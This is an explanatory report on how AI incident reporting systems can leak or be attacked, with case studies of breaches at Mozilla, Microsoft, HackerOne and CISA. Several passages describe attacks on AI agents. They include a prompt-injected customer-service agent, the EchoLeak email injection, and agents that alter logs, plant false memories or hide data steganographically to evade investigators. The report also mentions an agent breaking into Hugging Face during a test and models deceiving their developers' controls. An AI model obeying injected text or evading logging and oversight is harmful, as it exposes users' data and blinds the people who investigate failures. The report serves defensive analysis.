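# Data leaks from, and attacks on, AI incident reporting systems

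## What AI incident reports contain and who holds them

AI incident reporting means sending an account of a harmful event involving an AI system to a regulator, research group or public database outside the organisation where the event happened. The idea comes largely from aviation and medicine, where investigators collect accounts of accidents and near-accidents to find causes that recur across organisations.

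Collecting AI incident reports creates a security problem. A useful report explains how a system failed, and it often includes the conversation in which it failed, who was affected and which safeguards did not work. A large collection of these reports is worth stealing. Some people may instead try to corrupt it by filing false reports or hiding true ones. How serious these risks are depends first on what the reports contain and who holds them.

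### Incidents, reports and repositories

In the plainest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. An incident report is the account sent to an outside body, and a repository is a public or confidential collection of reports that one body holds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions of an incident vary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical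 infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Whether a definition of an incident includes near misses has a security consequence. A near miss is often a flaw that somebody noticed before it did damage. If nobody has fixed it yet, the report describes an unpatched vulnerability, a known security flaw for which no fix is available or installed. Definitions that require harm exclude many of these reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act's reporting duty is triggered by harm, not compromise, so recently discovered vulnerabilities in products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot fall outside it unless they lead to such harm.

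A second division separates safety incidents, in which an AI system harms others, from security incidents, in which someone attacks the system. The OECD blog post *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* gives examples of both. In the safety example, a British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials mistakenly fined an unrelated person. In the security example, someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through a dashboard and got an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. A security report must also cover how the attack works, how hard it is to repeat, how many people know of it and which other products share the weak component. Security practitioners publish flaws that attackers already know widely and keep little-known ones secret until a patch exists, so a security report is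 most dangerous when it is new.

Safety incidents and security incidents are hard to separate in practice. The OECD post recommends a clear route from "safety incident" to "security incident", because the first account of an event may not show whether a vulnerability caused it. A repository that invites only safety reports will therefore still receive some that explain how to carry out an attack. In some cases, the AI system is itself the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pustozerova and colleagues write about attacks on agents, but think their description of an agent could also be used for events like this one.

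### Who holds the reports

The best-known repositories are public. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Similar collections include the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD monitor draws on news media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also take submissions from the public. No law requires anyone to contribute to them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor do not hold the activity logs, system details and information about the tools an AI system used that an investigator would most want. Stealing data from these public collections would reveal little that a newspaper reader could not already find. False entries are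 a greater concern, because journalists and researchers rely on the collections' counts.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor concedes that companies and governments have not added their own records in the way he had hoped, partly because companies fear that a written record of harm will end up in court.

Voluntary confidential schemes aim to collect the records that companies will not publish. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the main public list of software vulnerabilities, runs an AI Incident Sharing scheme that takes reports in confidence and passes on anonymised versions. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger scheme, not yet built, called the national AI Incident Reporting Hub. It would probably be based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets standards and has no enforcement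 role. The hub's forms would require very little information but let reporters give as much detail as they liked. Contributors could reveal their names to hub staff alone, and only government agencies would see sensitive system specifications. The hub would also accept reports of dangerous capabilities that had not yet harmed anyone, such as the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. To attract reports, it would give contributors earlier or fuller access to its data. This is a sensible incentive, but it would let more people see sensitive accounts, and a hostile party could file a report to gain access.

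Congress has not created such a hub. Open States' page on an early bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), shows that the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, and lists no later action. A successor, H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), followed on 18 June 2026. It would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee's summary. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (Saxena, 2026) found eleven AI bills from the same committee still waiting in mid-September. In November, *With Mythos,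 a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still treated an incident-reporting regime as something Congress could set up.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already know how to handle security data and companies resist a record of security incidents less than a record of harms. This is probably right politically, but it would fill the first government repositories of AI incidents with the reports an attacker would most want.

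In Europe and some American states, the law requires companies to report some AI incidents to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. Pustozerova and colleagues say the duty applies from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has deferred the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The duty to report therefore applies before most of the rules on the systems it covers, and it is unclear how many reports will come in before the end of 2027. Those reports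 will be spread across many bodies. Most go to national market surveillance authorities, of which each of the 27 member states must have at least one. Some go to the European Commission's AI Office, which receives them when one company built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The EU's platform for software vulnerabilities is a separate channel.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents under Article 55 of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in Commitment 9 how to meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty applies whether or not a company signs. These reports also go to the AI Office. A late draft of the code, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for the chain of events that led to the incident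 and an analysis of its root causes, both of which make a report worth stealing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report every "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues give the time limits: 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term takes in:

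- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls, outside a test built to provoke this, where it materially raises catastrophic risk.

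The last item does not require any harm, and a full report on it would explain how the controls failed. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the Californian definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models".

At the federal level, mandatory reporting exists only in bills. One of them, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give frontier developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes a November outline that would let stricter state laws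 stand, though it has no bill text yet. For now, American developers have to obey the state laws. McGregor adds that neither the US nor Europe yet has the infrastructure to collect and analyse mandatory reports at scale, so its builders can still decide how much information it will hold.

### Why reports on agents hold more

A report of an older kind of AI failure fits on a page because it only has to describe an input and the bad output the system returned. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads documents, calls software tools, writes to its own memory and sometimes hands work to other agents. The cause of a failure may lie many steps before the damage, so an investigator needs the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote, decided and did.

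Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report on an attacked agent should record, and drew up a list of 17 elements. One is the full context, meaning all the input the model had, because a malicious instruction may sit there only briefly and leave no trace. Reads from and writes to memory matter because an attacker can store false information there long before it takes effect. The report also needs the exact arguments and responses of tool calls, since an otherwise harmless tool can do harm when a manipulated agent calls it. The list includes authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to log in to other services, as well as the agent's permissions and the chain of people or agents on whose behalf it acted. It also includes messages between agents, because malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next. The list reflects expert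 judgement rather than a count of what real reports contain. No security reporting standard for agents exists yet, and the AI Act's rules on logging do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why investigators need the extra detail. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but the public notices didn't explain how or why the assistant followed the instructions. To find out, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. The same items would also be useful to anyone who wanted to attack a similar assistant.

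Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, version numbers and descriptions of tools, while the developer keeps the complete logs for investigators who ask. A break-in at the repository would then expose less, but investigators would depend on what the developer still has. Anthropic, for instance, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when the paper appeared, and some business customers have agreements under which developers store nothing. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for an attack that someone plants gradually. They also distinguish the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, but they don't specify which evidence it should disclose.

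### An example report

In a hypothetical case, a broadband company runs an AI customer-service agent that reads emails, looks up accounts in the billing database and replies. An attacker sends a complaint with a hidden passage that tells the agent to fetch other customers' records and paste them into its answer. The agent does so. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the data a language model processes so that the model follows them. The company's report might contain the following.

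| Field | Content in the example | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack message | The complaint, with its hidden passage | Flaw |
| Product and model version | The release in use, and whether a fix exists | Flaw |
| Reasoning trace | The steps by which the agent came to treat the passage as an order | Flaw |
| Conversation history | Earlier emails from genuine customers | Person |
| Agent memory | Notes on customers' payment troubles and complaints | Person |
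| Tool calls | The database queries and the account records they returned | Person |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions to the agent | Trade secret |
| Messages between agents | A handover to a second agent that decides on refunds | Trade secret |
| Access token | The agent's key to the billing database | Organisational weakness |
| Permissions | Read access to every account, where one would have sufficed | Organisational weakness |
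| Response timeline | Nine days before a member of staff noticed | Organisational weakness |

Each label gives only the field's main exposure, and several fields have more than one. The system prompt, for example, is a trade secret that also helps an attacker word the next email. Unlike the other fields, the token lets a reader of the report log in without using the flaw, until the company cancels it.

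None of the AI-specific duties would clearly require the company to file this report. A customer-service agent for broadband is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the company does not develop frontier models. It would have to notify a data-protection authority of the breach under the EU's privacy law, but the notice would not have to include a trace. The detailed version would most likely go to a voluntary confidential scheme, if the company sent it anywhere.

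Security engineers want any such record to have confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the report can read it. If it leaks, a thief can send the same email to every other company that uses the product, and can look up which customers are behind on their bills. Integrity means that the report is complete and unaltered. If an intruder, or an employee with something to hide, deletes the tool calls, investigators might blame a badly configured database and leave the agent as it was. A forged report would send them looking for a flaw that a competitor's product does not have. Availability means that people can file and read reports when they need to. If a flood of junk submissions keeps the scheme's staff from opening this report for a month, other companies go on running the same agent without a warning. Measures that protect one of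 these properties can weaken another. Withholding the attack message from everyone outside the scheme protects its confidentiality, but also keeps it from companies that could have used it to test their own agents.

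## Expert analyses of how a reporting system can be attacked

The more a report contains, the more an attacker can gain from the reporting process. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew up the 17 elements that a report on an attacked agent should record, also describe how an attacker could cause an incident to read the report on it, keep an attack out of the reports, or hide data inside a report. False reports are another danger because they can overwhelm the people who have to check them, as recent trouble in software security has shown.

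### How the experts arrived at their list

Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse edited the paper, which appeared in September 2026. The 23 experts, who are its other authors, include staff of Microsoft's security response centre, IBM and Qualcomm, and academics who study attacks on machine learning. Each contributed on their own speciality, and according to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean agreement with every part.

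Like the 17 elements, the list of threats is expert judgement. The paper describes no questionnaire, vote or ranking, so readers cannot tell how many of the experts worry about a given attack. A survey would show that. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, for example, 76% of 51 respondents strongly agreed that AI laboratories should report accidents and near misses, according to a review by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. A count of real attacks would be better evidence than a survey, but there is little to count because detailed reporting on agents has barely begun.

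Two other papers, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), raise some of the same concerns. Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth co-wrote all three, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Pustozerova and colleagues also cite studies which found that people who attack AI systems overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model. Someone trying to steal a repository's contents would probably try these simpler methods first, and break-ins at comparable bodies are better evidence about those methods than expert analyses are.

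### Causing an incident to read the report

An attacker may damage a system solely to make its owner write a report about it. For example, the law might require the broadband company whose customer-service agent leaked other customers' records to report such events. A rival can email the agent and read its answers, but cannot see its standing instructions, its permissions or the second agent that decides on refunds. The rival sends an email that makes the agent cause reportable harm. The company's engineers investigate and describe these hidden details in a report to the authority. To learn them, the rival then only has to obtain the report.

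That last step is hard under current rules. The AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report to public authorities, which have no reason to pass the reports to competitors. Most of these reporting duties apply only after severe harm. Few companies would cause such harm to read a rival's system prompt, though a hostile state might.

Reports are easier to access in voluntary schemes, but these schemes cannot force anyone to report. An attacker could gain access to the proposed US hub's data by filing a report, but a company that suspected a trap could stay silent. Forced disclosure would become a practical danger if lawmakers required companies to report minor events and let many people read the reports. California's clause on deceptive models already covers events that harm nobody, although few people see the reports.

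### Keeping evidence without disclosing it

As a defence, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separating the evidence an organisation keeps for investigators from the information it discloses in a report. The broadband company could keep the full trace and report only the type of attack, the product version and the fact that the agent had wider access than it needed. The rival would learn nothing about refunds, and the access token would never leave the company.

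This keeps out secrets unrelated to the cause of the failure, but not a secret that is itself the cause. If the agent obeyed the attacker because of a badly worded sentence in its standing instructions, an honest account has to describe that sentence. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents only delays the problem. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to a final report.

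Attackers would still have reason to steal the full trace from the company or from any investigator who obtains a copy. The company can also hide its own mistakes, because it decides what to leave out.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest that investigators identify the root cause of a fault and reproduce it on a public model with unrelated data. They give the example of a string of text that makes a language model repeat sensitive passages from its training data. Other developers could try the string on their own models without learning anything about the model that first failed. An independent body would check that the public model shows the same fault and would keep the original company's name secret.

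The method depends on finding the right cause, which Bieringer and colleagues think may be hard or even impossible. It also protects the reporting company better than it protects everyone else, because the demonstration is a working attack that anyone who obtains it can use. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software normally wait an agreed time before publishing so that the maker can fix them. Many AI weaknesses have no reliable fix, so Bieringer and colleagues leave open how that practice could work for AI. They propose that organisations release harmful inputs in batches to give developers time to adapt, but the other companies would then wait longer for a warning.

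### Keeping an attack out of the report

An attacker who knows what a scheme records can plan around it. This is easy to learn when the law sets the reporting threshold, because laws are public. The attacker can keep each theft too small to report, or plant false information in an agent's memory and wait until the company has deleted that day's logs. An attacker who controls the agent can also have it alter the logs. If any of these works, investigators blame the wrong component or never open a case, and the attacker can use the same method on the next company.

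Storing logs in a tamper-evident form, where the agent cannot change them, lets investigators detect later alterations, but it does not reveal events that were never logged. Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses websites. Its log may record a click on a region of the page, when an investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". In a system of several agents, each part may work as intended while the combination causes harm, so no single log looks suspicious.

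Reports from people outside the company give investigators a second source, which an attacker cannot edit from within the system. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. This suggests that automated monitoring misses a great deal even when nobody is trying to evade it. The study covered incidents in general rather than concealed attacks, so it does not show how often outsiders would notice something that an attacker had tried to hide. A scheme that accepted reports only from companies' own monitoring systems would be easier to deceive than one that also accepted them from customers.

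No one knows how well these defences would hold up against a determined attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that security researchers have long studied attacks on forensic methods for ordinary computers, but have hardly begun to study attacks on forensic methods for AI agents, which might change their behaviour depending on whether someone files a report.

### Hiding data in a long report

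Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. In a written report, the choice between two synonyms or the last digit of a measurement could stand for a one or a zero. Pustozerova and colleagues fear that someone could use this to smuggle out trade secrets or personal data. The sender might be an employee of the reporting company, or an attacker who controls the agent that writes its reports. Software that checks outgoing messages lets the report through because the company sends it over an approved channel. An accomplice who can read the report then decodes the hidden message.

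Longer reports make it easier to hide data. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the "square root law", which Ker and colleagues (2008) tested on digital images. Under this law, the amount of data that someone can hide without raising the risk of detection grows with the square root of the size of the cover. If the same law held for incident reports, a report four times as long could hide about twice as much.

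Hiding data in incident reports is probably the least likely threat on the list. An employee who can write a report can usually also photograph a screen, and the scheme needs someone at the receiving end to read the hidden data. It makes most sense where reports are among the few things that leave a closely guarded network. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with fixed categories, mainly for privacy, and this would also leave less room for hidden messages. But people could not use a form made only of categories to describe a kind of failure that its designers did not foresee. If staff instead rewrote the narrative in their own words before passing it on, they would destroy most messages hidden in the wording and keep the explanation.

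A report can also harm its recipient through material that isn't hidden. Longpre and colleagues note that merely possessing sexual images of children may be a crime, even when someone submits them as evidence of what an AI model generated. Few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed give reporters guidance on this. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool they built, asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if so, directs the reporter to the proper authorities. This question protects against honest mistakes, but a person who wanted to get the recipient into trouble would answer no.

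### False reports and floods

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches online posts for cases of AI systems working covertly against their users. It lists doctored screenshots of conversations and exaggerated or false accounts of what happened among the unreliable evidence it has to deal with. Its scoring rules call for the lower score when in doubt, and it suggests contacting the person who made the claim when more certainty is needed. It compares itself with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines, and whose reports are useful as a collection even though no one can vouch for every one.

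The comparison works for honest mistakes, which matter less as the number of reports grows. It works less well for deliberate forgery, because a competitor who wants to get investigators to examine the wrong product needs only one convincing report.

Someone who wants to stop a reporting system from working can send it a great many reports, which don't have to be convincing. The best evidence comes from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026), who leads development of the open-source data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January 2026, ending a programme that had run since April 2019. Shortly before the programme closed, curl received seven AI-generated submissions in sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated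 submissions* (2026).

Stenberg had tried several defences. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. He eventually stopped paying for reports because payment gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith, according to the project's policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

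Google had the same problem despite its larger budget. On 1 October 2026, its open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws until at least the first quarter of 2027. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid. The Internet Bug Bounty has also paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

Genuine reports can also swamp a recipient. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that people hunting for bugs with AI pushed the Linux kernel to a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, which left its maintainers "completely overwhelmed". Recipients cannot safely discard all AI-assisted reports, either. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections in curl.

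Most of the people who flooded these programmes apparently wanted money. AI incident schemes generally don't pay, which should make accidental floods less likely. But there are other incentives to report. The AI Incident Database has a public leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports, as Sidhu and colleagues mention, and companies that fear being fined for not reporting may report too much. A saboteur needs no reward from the scheme and can use the same tools that overwhelmed curl.

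False reports can quickly create a backlog. Suppose a scheme's staff can check 40 reports a week and receive 30 genuine ones, and an attacker adds 100 false ones a week. The backlog grows by 90 a week and reaches 360 after four weeks. If staff check reports in order of arrival, a genuine report arriving at that point would wait nine weeks. Checking an AI incident could also take longer than checking a software bug, since the recipient may not have the model, data or tools that the agent used.

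Limits on submissions can also block reports of serious flaws. Apple capped the number of reports that one researcher can have open. HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting, describes how Bynario, an Italian security company, used AI to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One of them could give an attacker full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market price of $100,000 to $200,000. Apple's system refused the report of this flaw because Bynario had reached its limit. Apple later contacted the company and arranged to review the flaw by hand.

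Apple also asks for proof that an attack works. This filters out invented flaws but makes each report more useful to a thief, so a repository that accepted only demonstrated attacks would be more dangerous if it leaked. Checking reporters' identities would avoid that problem but remove anonymity, which only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey now offer. Mandatory schemes are less exposed to floods of false reports, because they receive reports from companies they can identify. Schemes that accept reports from the public are the most exposed.

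### One store, ten stores or ten copies

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports is a target for anyone who wants to exploit the flaws before they are fixed. FLARE-AI therefore stores no reports. Reporters fill in a form, download the report and decide whether to send it to developers, security agencies or databases.

Simple arithmetic shows what spreading reports across several stores can achieve. Suppose each store has a 2% chance of a breach in any year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate of real breach rates), breaches are independent, and a thief who gets into a store takes everything in it.

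| Arrangement | Expected share of records stolen | Chance that some records are stolen | Chance that all records are stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten stores with a tenth of the records each | 2% | 18% | Almost zero |
| Ten stores with a full copy each | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If each of ten stores has a 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). When each store holds a tenth of the records, the expected share exposed is 2% (10 × 2% × 1/10), the same as if a single store held them all. Splitting the records therefore replaces a small chance of exposing all of them with a larger chance of exposing some. Copying all the records to every store is much worse for confidentiality, but it helps availability because an attacker would have to reach all ten stores to destroy the records.

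Whether reports are safer in one store or in ten separate ones depends on what the thief wants. A thief who needs any single working attack on a popular product has a better chance against ten stores than against one, but has almost no chance against ten if the aim is to steal the whole collection and see which weaknesses recur across an industry.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every store is equally attractive to attackers. A central repository would draw more skilled and persistent attackers. If that raised its yearly chance of a breach to 6%, the expected loss would also rise to 6%, and ten obscure stores at 2% each would be the better choice. But small organizations often have small security budgets. If each of the ten stores had a 5% chance of a breach, the expected loss would be 5% and the chance of some loss about 40%. The expected loss from equal, separate stores is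 the average of their breach chances, so splitting reduces it only if the average small store is less likely to be breached than the large one.

Some records are also more valuable to thieves than others. Suppose one of the ten stores holds all the reports from developers of frontier models, and attackers concentrate on it, so that its chance of a breach is 10% while the other nine have a 1% chance each. The expected share of records stolen is 1.9%, slightly lower than the 2% for a single store, but the chance of losing the reports that thieves most want is five times as high. Breaches may also not be independent. If all ten stores run the same software, one flaw may expose them all.

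Real arrangements mix these patterns. National authorities in the EU resemble ten separate stores if each keeps its own country's reports, and come closer to ten copies if they share those reports in full. FLARE-AI has nothing to steal, but it lets a reporter send the same report to dozens of recipients, who each then hold a copy. Someone could also use it to send a false report to all of them at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse this feature.

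A reporting system could also separate reports by sensitivity. Brundage and colleagues (2020), whom Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, proposed that a neutral third party collect private accounts under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise them. A different organisation could then run the database, with strong encryption for private incidents. A thief who broke into the database would get only the anonymised versions, but the originals would be at risk for as long as the third party kept them.

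## Case reports of break-ins and insider leaks at similar reporting systems

Nobody had publicly reported a breach of an AI incident repository by December 2026, but thieves and insiders have taken data from older systems that hold similar material. Bug trackers and bug-bounty platforms contain working details of unpatched vulnerabilities. A US government tool held chemical plants' own accounts of their weak points, and crime tip lines store tips from people who believed they were anonymous. A detailed report on an AI agent could contain all three kinds of information.

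### Mozilla's bug tracker

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, records faults in a system called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but Mozilla hides reports of security flaws until it has fixed them. Richard Barnes of Mozilla announced in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) that an attacker had been reading the hidden reports.

Mozilla explained the theft in an FAQ published at the same time. The attacker had logged in to a privileged user's account. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, and a breach there exposed it. Mozilla confirmed that the attacker had access from September 2014 and saw signs that it had begun a year earlier.

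The attacker opened 185 hidden entries, of which 53 described severe vulnerabilities and 22 described minor security problems. Mozilla had hidden the other 110 for different reasons, such as commercial confidentiality. It had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe flaws by the time the attacker read about them. The attacker learned of the other ten before a fix was out:

- less than a week before, for two flaws;
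- between 7 and 36 days before, for five;
- 131, 157 and 335 days before, for the last three.

Malicious code on a Russian news site exploited one of the ten flaws to search visitors' computers for sensitive files and upload them, until Mozilla released a fix on 6 August 2015. Mozilla believed the attacker had learned of the flaw from Bugzilla, and found no sign that anyone had exploited the others. This is the best-documented case of a stolen report leading to attacks on the public.

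Mozilla made everyone with access to security reports change their password and turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It also gave fewer people privileged access and restricted what each of them could do.

A similar theft from an AI repository might do more damage. By the time the thief saw the severe reports, four-fifths of the flaws they described had already been fixed in the latest version of the browser. Many AI weaknesses have no reliable fix, so a thief who took 53 reports on manipulated agents might find that most of the attacks still worked.

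### Microsoft's internal bug database

Microsoft had a similar theft in 2013 but did not tell the public what the thieves had accessed. In February of that year, it said that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data. In *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (2017), Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that, according to five former employees, the intruders had got into the database where Microsoft tracked unfixed flaws in its own products, including Windows. Microsoft declined to discuss it, so the account relies on the former employees.

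The same group of hackers had also broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. They used a flaw in Java, which is widely installed software, to take over employees' Macs, and moved from there into company networks. Little more than a password protected the Microsoft database. Menn does not report how long the hackers had access or how many flaws they read about.

To find out whether anyone had used the stolen information, Microsoft compared the flaws in the database with attacks on other organisations at the time. It concluded that the attackers could have learned of those flaws elsewhere. Some of the former employees thought this study had too little data. It relied partly on automatic crash reports, and a skilled attack usually doesn't crash the computer. The evidence that nobody used the stolen flaws is therefore much weaker than Mozilla's evidence that somebody did.

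According to the former employees, Microsoft then cut the database off from the rest of its corporate network and required a second proof of identity. It probably fixed the flaws within months. The best response to such a theft is to fix everything the thief has read about, but the operator of an AI incident repository could only ask each developer to do so.

### An employee at HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. Its staff triage incoming reports, checking them and passing the valid ones to the customer. On 22 June 2022, a customer complained that a stranger had sent it a vulnerability report outside the platform, in threatening language. The report closely resembled one the customer had already received through HackerOne.

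HackerOne's *June 2022 Incident Report* describes an employee who used a false name to send customers security flaws that outside researchers had already reported. The employee, who had joined on 4 April and did triage for many customers' programmes, contacted seven customers and collected a handful of payments. HackerOne cut off the employee's access on 23 June and dismissed them a week later.

HackerOne found the culprit within a day because it had logged who opened each report. Only one employee had opened every report that customers thought had been copied. Payment records and network traffic then tied the false name to that employee. The company promised to monitor its staff more closely.

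A customer reported the problem because the employee had tried to sell companies information they already had. Someone selling the same reports to a criminal group would have had no reason to contact the customers. The logs worked well, but only once somebody knew to look at them.

Passwords and encryption do little to stop leaks by employees whose job is to read the reports, and an AI incident reporting system needs such employees too. The system could limit each employee to their assigned cases, but the HackerOne employee may well have been assigned some of the stolen reports as part of their normal work.

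### The US chemical-security tool

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on how to keep attackers out, also ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Plants with dangerous chemicals used the tool to submit lists of what they held, assessments of their vulnerabilities and site security plans. They also submitted personal details of employees and visitors for the government to check against its list of suspected terrorists.

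From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device that let users connect to the tool remotely. The manufacturer, Ivanti, had announced flaws in these devices on 10 January, and on 19 January CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect theirs. The intruder installed a program for sending commands to the device and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January, took the system offline and isolated it from the rest of its network.

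CISA told the plants in June 2024 that it had found no evidence that anyone copied data, but that the intruder might have been able to reach the plants' submissions. The number of people potentially affected made the break-in a "major incident" under federal rules. CISA also said that it had encrypted all the information in the tool and that the intruder's type of access did not extend to the encryption keys, which, if right, would have made any copied file unreadable.

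Quick detection and well-protected keys probably made this the least harmful of the break-ins. But much of the data no longer had a clear purpose, because the law behind the chemical-security programme had expired on 28 July 2023 and Congress had not renewed it. Six months later, the tool still held personal details that plants had submitted since December 2015. Data minimisation means collecting, sharing and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Applying it would have required a decision about those records when the programme stopped. Proposed AI schemes depend on legislation that could lapse in the same way, so their founding rules should specify what happens to the reports if it does.

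### A leak by an authorised recipient

Sensitive material can leak without a break-in when the operator shares it with outsiders. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes, so their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for using a computer from a distance. Within days, code that could crash an unpatched machine appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written to demonstrate the problem. He had sent the data only to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to manufacturers. After investigating, Microsoft announced in May that a member of its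 programme, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft expelled the company and said it had tightened its own controls.

Auriemma could identify the leak because the code contained his own data. An operator can create the same kind of evidence on purpose by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, but this only helps after a leak and only if the leaked copy becomes public.

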